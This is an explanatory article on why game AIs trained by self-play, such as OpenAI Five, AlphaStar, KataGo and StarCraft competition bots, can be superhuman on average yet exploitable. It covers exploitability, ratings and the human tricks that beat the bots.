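# Why human players can beat game AIs trained by self-play

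## What does it mean for a game AI to be superhuman and still exploitable?

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go, poker and several video games. Since the mid-2010s, their developers have relied heavily on self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. A program counts as superhuman when it wins most of its games against the strongest human players. Some superhuman programs have still lost to people who found a weakness in their play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five defeated the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, then lost games to some of the online teams that played it a few days later. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that human experts could consistently beat KataGo, a Go program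 stronger than any professional, with a strategy that loses to amateurs.

A game AI can be superhuman on average against the opponents it meets and still do badly against the opponent that suits it worst. Both are measures of how strong it is, but most headlines about game AI report the average.

### How the programs learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In a game, the obvious reward is the result. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind published in 2019, received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). OpenAI also gave its Dota 2 program smaller rewards during the game, for collecting resources among other things, and found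 them important for training to succeed.

Training changes the program's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million adjustable numbers. It took in everything the program had observed so far in the game and produced a probability for each available action, so the same situation could lead to different actions. Go programs also search through possible continuations before each move, guided by the network's estimates, so their policy is the network and the search together.

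In self-play, the current policy plays both sides of each game. Training shifts the policy towards whatever won, and the updated policy plays both sides of the next games. The policy therefore faces an opponent at its own skill level, and developers don't have to supply one. Many developers also mix in older versions. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions.

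Developers usually freeze the policy before they release it. A frozen policy still reacts to what happens within a game, and may remember the whole of that game, but unlike a human player, it carries nothing over to the next one. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that nobody wins professional StarCraft matches by provoking the same obvious mistake over and over. This is a good plan against a frozen policy, because an attacker can lose fifty games while looking for a weakness and then exploit it until the developer changes the policy.

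### The three games

Dota 2 is a team game that Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities and strengthens it during the game, partly by buying items with gold. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what the other team is doing elsewhere. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action roughly seven times a second, or some 20,000 times a game.

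StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game that competitors mostly play one against one. Each player picks one of three races with different units and buildings, starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and builds an army. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. As in Dota 2, a "fog of war" covers much of the map, so players see enemy units only within sight of their own and must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. Games last around ten minutes and run in real time, without turns.

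Go is a board game for two players who can both see the whole board, normally a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns to place a stone or pass, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. White receives extra points for moving second, 6.5 in the matches of Wang and colleagues. A game lasts about 150 moves and ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which remaining stones are dead, meaning beyond saving, and remove them before counting. The programs in Wang and colleagues' matches used rules under which the computer scores the board automatically, which matters for one of the attacks on KataGo.

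### Ratings measure results against the opponents met

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number and adjusts it after every game. The gap between two players' numbers predicts the result, so a player who leads by 200 points has an expected score of about 76%. Microsoft's TrueSkill extends the idea to teams and to games with many players. StarCraft II uses its own version, the Match Making Rating (MMR). In the model that Blizzard gave DeepMind, a player with a well-established rating who leads by 568 points should win about 84% of the time.

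A rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents used to measure it. OpenAI tracked its program during training by playing it against a fixed set of reference agents. On the TrueSkill scale it used, an agent that acts at random rates zero, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. AlphaStar's rating came from games against people on Blizzard's public online ladder, where it finished above 99.8% of ranked players. It played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system, so few of them could have known what they were facing, and they had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

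Ratings also count all wins the same way, regardless of how the program won. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's earlier victories over two professionals, in December 2018, probably owed much to bursts of fast and accurate commands in battle that he could not find in human play. A program may have superhuman speed but mediocre judgement, and a single rating does not distinguish between these abilities.

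### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

The other quantity comes from game theory and is clearest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A *best response* to a fixed policy is a strategy that does as well as possible against that policy, though it may do badly against other opponents. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, called the *value* of the game. Playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees the first player at least this value on average, and the second player at least its negative, whatever the opponent does.

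*Exploitability* is the distance between that guarantee and what a given policy can be sure of. Write π for the policy, σ for an opponent's strategy, u(π, σ) for the average result of π against σ, and v for the value of the game to the player using π. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

The minimum is π's result against the best response, the opponent it does worst against. Exploitability is therefore how much more the best response wins against π than it would win against perfect play. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium strategy.

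The calculation is easy to see in rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses at random, with a 40% chance of rock, 30% of paper and 30% of scissors. Against this player, an opponent who always chooses paper gains an average of 0.1 points per game, one who always chooses rock breaks even, and one who always chooses scissors loses an average of 0.1 points.

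| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average points per game for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The best response is to always play paper. Mixing the three choices only averages their scores, so no opponent can expect to win more than 0.1 points a game, which is the player's exploitability. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited, because every reply wins as often as it loses.

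Researchers often report exploitability for a pair of strategies instead of a single one. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players use the 40/30/30 mix, each could gain 0.1 and the average is again 0.1. Some software reports the sum, 0.2, so published figures for the same pair can differ by a factor of two. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues show in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that one can compute the exploitability of a pair without first working out perfect play, because the value of the game to one player is minus its value to the other, and the two values cancel in the sum.

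An equilibrium player can't be exploited, but as *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out, it gives up whatever a best response would have earned from a weak opponent. Against an opponent who always plays rock, for example, the even mix only breaks even, while constant paper would win every game. But a best response can itself be highly exploitable, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes. Constant paper wins an average of 0.1 points a game from the 40/30/30 player but loses every game to constant scissors. A strategy that reliably beats a strong program can therefore be a terrible way to play the game in general.

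### Why a high rating puts no ceiling on exploitability

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors club has nine members who always play rock and a tenth who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. A newcomer who always plays paper beats the nine every time, breaks even on average with the tenth, and tops the table with an average of 0.9 points a game. The tenth member averages about zero. Yet the newcomer's exploitability is 1, the worst possible, while the tenth member's is 0. Always playing paper loses on average only to someone who plays scissors more often than rock, and the club has no such member, so its results don't reveal the newcomer's weakness.

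In larger games too, a rating is roughly an average over the opponents a program has faced, while exploitability depends on the possible opponent that does best against it. A high average doesn't limit how badly the program can do against an opponent it has never faced. The rating also barely changes when that opponent first appears. A program that has won 99% of 9,999 games and then loses one to a newly discovered trick still has a record of 98.99%. If more opponents learn the trick, the program's rating will fall even though its policy hasn't changed.

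Timbers and colleagues briefly trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with six cards, using a standard reinforcement learning method. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 points a game from it, while a best response would have won about 2.4, averaged over the two seats. By the second measure, the agent was slightly *more* exploitable than one that picks its actions at random. The agent was weak, as they acknowledged, so the experiment proves nothing about champion-level programs. But it does show that a sound opponent that doesn't try to exploit anyone can win less than half of what a best response would. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns developers that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have only learned those opponents' quirks.

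Researchers can't report exploitability for the games that interest people, because nobody can compute it. Computing it requires an exact best response, which means going through the whole tree of possible games. That is easy in Leduc poker, which has 936 distinct situations from the players' point of view. It is barely feasible in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has around 10^14 decision points, and infeasible in Go, which has around 10^170.

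Researchers can search for a good response to an AI's policy. Once that policy is fixed, the AI is effectively part of the environment, so the other player faces a single-player problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact exploitability for small poker games and, for larger games, trains a fresh opponent against the frozen policy. An agent trained only to beat one particular AI is called an adversary, and its target the victim. The adversary's winnings give only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since the true best response does at least as well. A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too short or misdirected.

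In games like chess and Go, a very strong program with one losing line that an opponent can always steer into is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues give this example for chess and suggest also measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for instance by how much training an adversary needs. Wang and colleagues likewise report how much computation their attacks took along with the win rates. Perfect play is out of reach in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go, so every program for these games has some weakness, and it seems right to judge them by whether a person can find that weakness and use it again.

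### More than two players

An equilibrium strategy's guarantee depends on the game having two players with opposed interests. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one differs from the other two, that player gives each of them a point. If all three match, no one gains or loses points. "Everyone plays heads" is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses two points. But if the other two both switch to tails, a player who keeps to heads also loses two points, despite following the equilibrium strategy. A player who tosses a coin still loses one point a game on average against two opponents who always match each other.

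*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability for any number of players as the average amount a player could gain by switching strategy alone. However, the convergence result it cites, that a certain kind of training approaches an equilibrium, covers only two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, zero exploitability means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it does not guarantee safety against opponents who change their strategies together.

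Go and one-against-one StarCraft II have two players, so the guarantees apply in principle, even if no program comes close to achieving them. Dota 2 is also a two-player zero-sum game if each team counts as one player. But if all ten players are counted separately, a team can get stuck in an equilibrium where no single player gains by switching strategy, though the team would gain if all five switched at once. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists this need for cooperation among the reasons an equilibrium is hard to reach. OpenAI Five played almost as a single player, since copies of one network controlled all five heroes and shared almost everything they saw. Its human opponents had to coordinate by talking to one another.

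## Why is an AI with a fixed build easy to beat?

A build is the order in which a player plans to buy items in Dota 2, or to make buildings and units in StarCraft. An AI that always follows the same build is easy to beat because an opponent can learn it in one game and prepare the best reply for the next. Choosing from a list of builds makes an AI harder to predict. But if it has trained only against those builds, an opponent can still surprise it with a different one.

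### Scripted bots for StarCraft

Since 2010, programmers have entered bots (programs that play the whole game) in annual competitions for StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 predecessor of StarCraft II. Two of the main competitions, AIIDE and CIG, are named after the academic conferences that host them. Most early bots followed hand-written rules, and many had only one plan.

Churchill (2016), an organiser of AIIDE and the developer of one of its bots, describes the competition's early years in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*. The 2010 winner, Overmind, defended its base until it could make Mutalisks, which are fast flying units, and then used them to pick off undefended enemy units. Its developers didn't enter it in 2011. They said it had proved very vulnerable to a rush, an attack with cheap units in the first minutes of the game, and that all three of the game's races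 could beat it this way. They also didn't want to publish its code, which the new rules required.

ZZZBot, a bot that only rushed, won the 2015 CIG competition with 81% of its games. According to *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016), it collected 200 minerals, began the building that produces Zerglings (small, cheap attackers), and sent the Zerglings to the enemy base. A player who reacts quickly can stop this attack easily, but most of the other bots didn't react in time. Oh, a former StarCraft II professional, then played most of the entrants himself. He easily held off ZZZBot's Zerglings, and the bot had no way to recover. Against tscmoo, the runner-up, he saw from its buildings that it planned to make flying units and prepared for them, but the bot carried on with its plan and lost.

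Other programmers can also prepare for a fixed plan. ICEBot won the 2014 CIG competition with a win rate of 83%. Its developers made only slight changes for the new maps in 2015, and it came seventh with 54%. Churchill's UAlbertaBot won AIIDE in 2013, using the same rush against every opponent but one. He entered the same version in 2014, when several rivals had written strategies to beat it, and it came fifth at CIG and seventh at AIIDE.

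Churchill used the same approach against his rivals in 2015. He ran test games for several days against bots from earlier competitions and wrote builds to counter some of them. One bot, Ximp, always built Carriers, which are powerful flying ships, so UAlbertaBot prepared anti-aircraft units whenever it met Ximp. Churchill says this was a gamble because his rivals could have changed their strategies, but many hadn't. UAlbertaBot came fourth overall and won more than half its games against every other entrant.

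### Choosing an opening from past results

From 2012, the AIIDE organisers let bots save files between rounds, so a bot could record which of its openings had worked against each opponent. UAlbertaBot had three openings that year and chose between them with UCB-1, a standard formula for choosing between options while still learning how good they are. In its usual form, it gives each opening *i* the score

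$$\text{win rate}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where *n* is the number of games played so far against this opponent and *n<sub>i</sub>* the number in which the bot used opening *i*. The bot plays the opening with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for openings that it has rarely tried. Suppose it has won 60% of 16 games with one opening and 50% of 4 games with another. The scores are about 0.60 + 0.61 = 1.21 and 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72, so the bot tries the less successful opening again, in case its poor record was bad luck.

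UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% at the start of the 2012 competition to 68.6% at the end. But two of its three openings were badly programmed, and it lost games while testing them. Churchill concluded that the bot would have come second instead of third if it had used its best rush every time. Aiur, a bot that usually repeated its most successful opening and occasionally picked one at random, improved from 50% to 58.5% during the 2013 competition.

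By 2017, a bot that didn't learn between games was at a disadvantage. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues report in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that a bot called Iron led that year's AIIDE competition for most of its 110 rounds, although it learned nothing between rounds. Its win rate slowly fell while those of ZZZKBot and PurpleWave rose, and both overtook it near round 85. ZZZKBot, the 2015 rush bot, now had four rushes and chose between them using its record against each opponent. All three bots finished close together, with win rates between 81% and 84%.

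A bot can also learn its strategy in advance, but how well it plays then depends on which opponents it practises against. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) describes LastOrder, a bot that trained against the 28 entrants of the 2017 AIIDE competition. It won 83% of 8,000 test games against them, then came 11th of 25 in the 2018 competition. Its developers blamed part of the drop on the training set, which included only four bots that played the Terran race, and LastOrder did badly against two new Terran bots. It still won about 75% of its games against most of the other newcomers. The 83% also somewhat overstates LastOrder's strength, because the opponents in that test couldn't learn from one game to the next.

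### What human players did to the bots

Tyson (2017), in *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*, reports that the professional player Song Byung-gu faced StarCraft bots at Sejong University in Seoul on 31 October 2017. He beat four of them 4–0: ZZZKBot, tscmoo, Facebook's CherryPi and the university's own MJ bot. BBC News' *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reports that the four games took him 27 minutes in total. Tscmoo lost despite carrying out 19,000 actions a minute, while top players manage up to 600. In an interview reported by Lee (2017) in *'AI still has long way to go'*, Song called the bots' playing styles "structured and stereotyped". Kim Kyung-joong, who led the development of MJ bot, said that it followed scripts and couldn't make decisions in real time.

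Čertický and colleagues, including Kim, list only three bots at the event, leaving out CherryPi. They also report the results of two weaker players. A novice lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo and beat MJ bot only because of a programming error, while a mid-level player lost to all three. Song was far stronger than either player, so his 4–0 alone doesn't show how much the bots' fixed plans contributed to their losses. He also played each bot only once, so he couldn't study one over several games. Oh's win against tscmoo is better evidence, because he saw what the bot was planning and the bot didn't change its plan.

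Most bots of the time chose a strategy at the start and followed it to the end, even if the opponent did something unexpected. Human players could also spot a bot's habit and exploit it within the same game. Čertický and colleagues describe a player who noticed that a bot's army chased his Zergling whenever it came close. He used this one unit to lead the army around the map while he built up his own forces for a final attack. The bot may have correctly calculated each time that its army could beat a single Zergling, but it didn't account for the time it was losing. The 2012 version of UAlbertaBot had a similar flaw. Early in the game, all its workers would chase any enemy scout instead of gathering resources, which lost it several games outright.

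An obvious improvement is to let the bot change strategy during the game. In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) trained a Brood War bot to switch strategies based on what it could see of the opponent, and it won substantially more games than with a fixed strategy. But strategy is still difficult for Brood War bots. *NeuroPAL* (2025) describes running the economy and production as much harder than controlling units in battle.

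### An example with three builds

At the 2011 AIIDE competition, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is called non-transitivity. Yin and colleagues count both StarCraft and Dota 2 among the games that have it. In such a game, there may be no build that does well against all the others, so if a player always uses the same build, the opponent can choose one that beats it.

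In an invented game, each player chooses one of three builds. A *rush* attacks early. An *economy* build makes extra workers first and has a bigger army later. A *defence* build protects the base from early attacks. Rush beats economy 70% of the time, defence beats rush 75% of the time, and economy beats defence 65% of the time. When both players choose the same build, each wins half the time.

| Win rate of | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence |
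|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 70% | 25% |
| Economy | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Defence | 75% | 35% | 50% |

A bot that always plays economy loses 70% of its games to an opponent who always rushes. Always rushing loses 75% of games to defence, and always defending loses 65% to economy.

The bot can protect itself by choosing its build at random with the right probabilities, *r* for rush, *e* for economy and *d* for defence. An opponent who rushes does 20 points better than even against economy and 25 points worse than even against defence. These must cancel out for rushing to bring no advantage, so 20*e* = 25*d*. An opponent who plays economy gains 15 points against defence and loses 20 against rush, which gives 15*d* = 20*r*. An opponent who plays defence gains 25 points against rush and loses 15 against economy, which gives 25*r* = 15*e*. The three probabilities must also add up to 1, so *r*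 = 1/4 (25%), *e* = 5/12 (41.7%) and *d* = 1/3 (33.3%).

The opponent's win rate is then the same whatever they play:

- Rush: 0.25 × 50% + 0.417 × 70% + 0.333 × 25% = 50%
- Economy: 0.25 × 30% + 0.417 × 50% + 0.333 × 65% = 50%
- Defence: 0.25 × 75% + 0.417 × 35% + 0.333 × 50% = 50%

This mix is the Nash equilibrium of the invented game. An AI that always plays economy wins 30% of its games against a rush instead of 50%, so its exploitability is 20 percentage points of win rate.

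As in rock-paper-scissors, this safety means winning less often against a predictable opponent. Constant rush would win 70% of games against constant economy, while the mix wins only 50%. Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) tested this trade-off in *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, using bots from the 2015 AIIDE competition as the strategies. Their results suggest that a player does better by departing from the equilibrium when the opponent chooses its strategies badly.

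The 50% guarantee has two other limits. It assumes that the opponent commits to a build without seeing the bot's choice, but StarCraft players can scout. If a scout discovers an economy build early enough, the opponent can still switch to an attack, and choosing economy at random doesn't protect the bot. The guarantee also covers only the three builds in the table. A new build that broke even with rush and beat both economy and defence 60% of the time would win 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 60% = 57.5% of its games against the mix. OpenAI ran into this problem with its first Dota 2 bot.

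### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one Dota 2. The players fight over a single lane, a path between the two bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along the lane in waves from both sides, and each side has defensive towers. A player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower.

The bot learned by self-play, but only for one narrow version of the game, in which both sides had to play the same hero, Shadow Fiend. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that the bot couldn't play any other kind of match. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan noted in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the network therefore had to understand only one hero and that the same policy could play both sides.

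OpenAI's developers also drew up a list of a few dozen item builds that the bot could use, and picked one of them for evaluation, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). Because the bot trained against versions of itself, it practised only against builds from the list. OpenAI Five's item purchases were later scripted too, and DeepMind used build orders from human games to train AlphaStar.

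The bot improved quickly. In early May 2017, a tester with a rating of 1,500, near the bottom of the Dota 2 player base, said he was improving faster than the bot. Three months later, it was beating professionals in the week of The International, the game's biggest tournament.

| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Games won and lost by the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
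| 7 | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 11 | Dendi, a former world champion | 2–0 |

OpenAI kept training the bot between matches, so these players faced different versions. Sumail, whom OpenAI described as the top one-on-one player in the world, called the 10 August version unbeatable. He then played the previous day's version, which had beaten Arteezy ten times in a row, and went 2–1. After the match with Dendi, OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) that the bot had been undefeated against many top professionals that week. However, it had lost a game to Pajkatt.

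Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores a charge when an enemy within sight uses an ability, and its owner can spend the charges to regain health. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand and other items. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. It presumably attacked because it expected Pajkatt to run out of health first.

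To fix this, OpenAI added the wand build to the list and continued training. By Thursday, the bot had learned to cast its main attack, Shadowraze, from out of the opponent's sight, so that the opponent's wand gained no charge. OpenAI's developers didn't know the game worked this way until Sumail pointed out what the bot was doing.

Further training also produced a new problem. On Wednesday afternoon, a few hours before the match with Arteezy, the developers found that the latest version lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. It had learned to bait other copies of the bot into attacking. As a stopgap, they used Monday's version for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished this fix twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. With more self-play, the bot later learned to counter the bait, which solved the problem.

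### How the public beat the bot

OpenAI also let visitors to The International play the bot, and they played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means. Valve offered 50 Shadow Fiend costumes as prizes for beating it. Dot Esports reported that players had claimed all 50 by the end of the day, and that the winners weren't professionals. OpenAI didn't publish how many games the bot lost, but even 50 losses in 1,000 would leave it with a 95% win rate.

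OpenAI sorted the successful tricks into three types. The strangest was *creep pulling*. Creeps chase an enemy hero who attracts their attention. The player walked past the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps enter the lane, got a new wave to chase him, and led it away. He repeated this with each new wave until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. This left the bot's side of the lane short of defenders, and its tower eventually fell, which won him the game. The bot had trained against copies of itself that fought for the lane in the usual way, so an opponent who abandoned the fight to collect creeps was probably quite new to it. One winner told other players online that the general strategy was to take the first tower (htxt, 2017).

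Other players started by buying two cheap items, an *Orb of Venom*, which slows the enemy, and a *Wind Lace*, which makes its owner faster. These gave the player a large speed advantage while both heroes were still at level 1. The player could catch the bot, kill it, and use the head start from that kill to get the second one needed to win. The trick worked because the bot had had little or no practice against that pair of items so early in the game. OpenAI didn't publish its list of builds, but it said the fix would be similar to the one for Pajkatt's wand, which suggests that this pair wasn't on the list.

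The *early raze* took much more skill. Shadowraze hits an area at a set distance in front of the hero, so it misses if the player misjudges how far away the target is. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000, in the top 1% of Dota 2 players, killed the bot at level 1 by hitting it with three to five razes in quick succession. The bot used Shadowraze all the time, but in training it had probably not met an opponent who concentrated on landing a series of razes so early. If its own copies rarely tried this, training would have done little to teach it to keep out of range.

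Not every odd tactic worked. One player tried to distract the bot by sending couriers, the animals that carry items to the heroes, towards it, but this failed. Players had to find unfamiliar situations that the bot handled badly, and they had over a thousand games in which to search.

### Randomised training

OpenAI had met a milder form of this problem earlier in the project and solved it by making the training games more varied. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) describes a practice task in which the bot had to hunt down and kill a human-controlled hero on a circular island without dying itself. The bot could beat scripted opponents but not people. OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman explained that people moved differently from the opponents in training, so the bot mispredicted where they would go.

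The developers began to randomize the units' properties during training, including their health, speed and starting level. Sometimes heroes couldn't walk at all for a while. If every opponent has the same speed and health, a bot can do well by learning when the opponent will arrive and how many hits will kill it. Once these numbers vary from game to game, the bot has to respond to what it observes. The variation also creates lopsided fights, which are less common between two equal copies of the same policy.

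After this change, the bot began to beat people. Later, when a test player kept beating the one-on-one bot, the developers increased the randomisation and he started to lose (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI gave no win rates for either case, and the rest of the training system was improving at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from randomisation.

Randomisation also prepares a bot only for the kinds of variation its developers think of. Changing a hero's health doesn't produce an opponent who leads the creeps away or add a missing item to the list of builds. Randomisation isn't guaranteed to work even for a property they do vary. OpenAI had randomised movement speed, but visitors still beat the bot by moving faster than it did.

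OpenAI thought it could fix the three exploits one at a time, as it had done with the magic wand. It didn't think this would be enough for the full five-a-side game, in which, it wrote, "such issues aren't exploits at all". With ten heroes on the map and hundreds of items to choose from, unusual situations are a normal part of play. Developers can't list them all in advance, so OpenAI concluded that its next system would have to cope with situations it had never seen.

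## How did human teams beat OpenAI Five at Dota 2?

In 2018, professional teams beat OpenAI Five in long games, after holding out against its early attacks. More training made it much stronger, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for just over three days, and it lost 42 of 7,257 games. One team beat it ten times in a row, avoiding fights and attacking buildings it had left undefended.

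### Restrictions and scripts

OpenAI Five controlled its five heroes with copies of one network and played a reduced version of Dota 2. Both teams chose their heroes from a pool of 17 instead of the full game's 117. OpenAI also removed a few items, such as Manta Style, that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have taken extra programming.

OpenAI (2019) explains that its developers trained the program with pools of up to 25 heroes for several weeks. With the new heroes, it reached about the level of the top 5% of players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against the champions. In a Reddit question session that nadipity hosted for the OpenAI team, a player pointed out that 17 heroes can form 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 167.5 million for all 117. The small pool meant that opponents could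 only use heroes the program had practised against, so it avoided many of the game's surprises.

Hand-written scripts also made some decisions for the network. Berner and colleagues list four: the order in which each hero bought items, the order in which it improved its abilities, which items it kept ready for use or in reserve, and how its item courier moved. The developers tried letting the network manage the reserve items, but it did no better than the script, and they removed this change before the match against the champions because training had become unstable.

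In real matches, each hero always followed a fixed shopping list. In training, OpenAI varied the lists by deleting random items and adding others that people often bought for the same hero. It also varied the heroes on each team and, as with the one-on-one bot, their starting properties. So although the fixed lists resemble the weakness of the StarCraft bots, the program had practised against many combinations of items, and Berner and colleagues say it did well against the wide variety that people chose.

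OpenAI Five's own scripted item list was a more lasting problem, because it couldn't change its purchases in response to its opponents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, tweeted that "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training", according to ONE Esports.

### Long games in 2018

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played a benchmark match in San Francisco against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI had just given it a way to choose its own heroes. The network already estimated its chance of winning throughout a game, so the developers computed this estimate for the start of each of about 11 million possible match-ups. A search program then used these estimates to find the best pick at each turn.

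According to OpenAI (2018), the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% after the first draft (the choice of heroes) and 76% after the second, and it won both games. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Its estimate was 2.9% before the start and rose to 17% at one point, but it lost. This defeat is weak evidence of how well the program played, because the line-up may have been too weak for any team to win with. In a normal match, opponents don't choose the other side's heroes.

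OpenAI Five's next losses are more informative. Four days later, it lost two of three games in a private match against Team Secret, a professional team. At The International later that month, it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the 18 best teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars. Berner and colleagues give the results and lengths of these games and of the later matches.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by the AI | Length of wins (minutes) | Length of losses (minutes) |
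|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | – | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese stars | 0–1 | – | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | – |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24 to 28 | – |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 | – |

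In the games Berner and colleagues list up to the end of August 2018, every OpenAI Five win took less than 32 minutes and every loss more than 35. This is partly because human teams surrendered in five of the seven games they lost, while the program always played on. But the difference also fits the program's style at the time. Berner and colleagues write that early versions sought large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. The program often won within 20 minutes if it got ahead, but if it fell behind, it had no way to recover and lost slowly.

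The games at The International followed a similar course. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* reports that it killed more heroes than its opponents in both games and won most of the team fights. But it bought questionable items, rarely left a lane to ambush an enemy elsewhere, and put its wards, which let a team see part of the map, in the wrong places.

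A late rule change may also have hurt the program's play. At the benchmark, every hero had its own courier, which opponents couldn't kill. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so the program's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. At The International, each team had a single courier that could die, and the program had trained under this rule for only six days. OpenAI didn't think the change caused the defeats. The program's earlier loss to Team Secret supports this view, because that match still used the old couriers.

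### The win over the world champions

OpenAI mostly responded with more training. By April 2019, the program had used eight times as much computing power as at The International, and it won 99.9% of its games against the August version. That test somewhat favoured the newer program, because both had to play on the latest version of Dota 2. The October games against Team Lithium were better evidence of improvement, since the program won two that lasted over 48 minutes.

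OG, the winners of The International 2018, faced OpenAI Five on 13 April 2019. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose their heroes for the first game to exploit the AI's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and unpredictable play. They picked Riki, who can turn invisible, and Earthshaker, who can block an enemy's path with a ridge of rock.

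The plan worked at first. About five minutes into the game, OG killed three of the program's heroes in quick succession. Player.One credits the program's recovery to early buybacks, in which a player pays gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Human players usually save this gold for later. After about 18 minutes, the program killed three of OG's heroes in a row and estimated its chance of winning at 95%. OG lost that game and then the second, which lasted only 21 minutes. But two games gave them little opportunity to test and improve their ideas.

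### The public Arena

OpenAI Five Arena let many more people play against OpenAI Five. OpenAI wanted to know whether players could exploit the program or beat it reliably. Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a "cheese", gamers' slang for an unsporting trick, that it would have trouble with. From the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, for a total of 42 wins.

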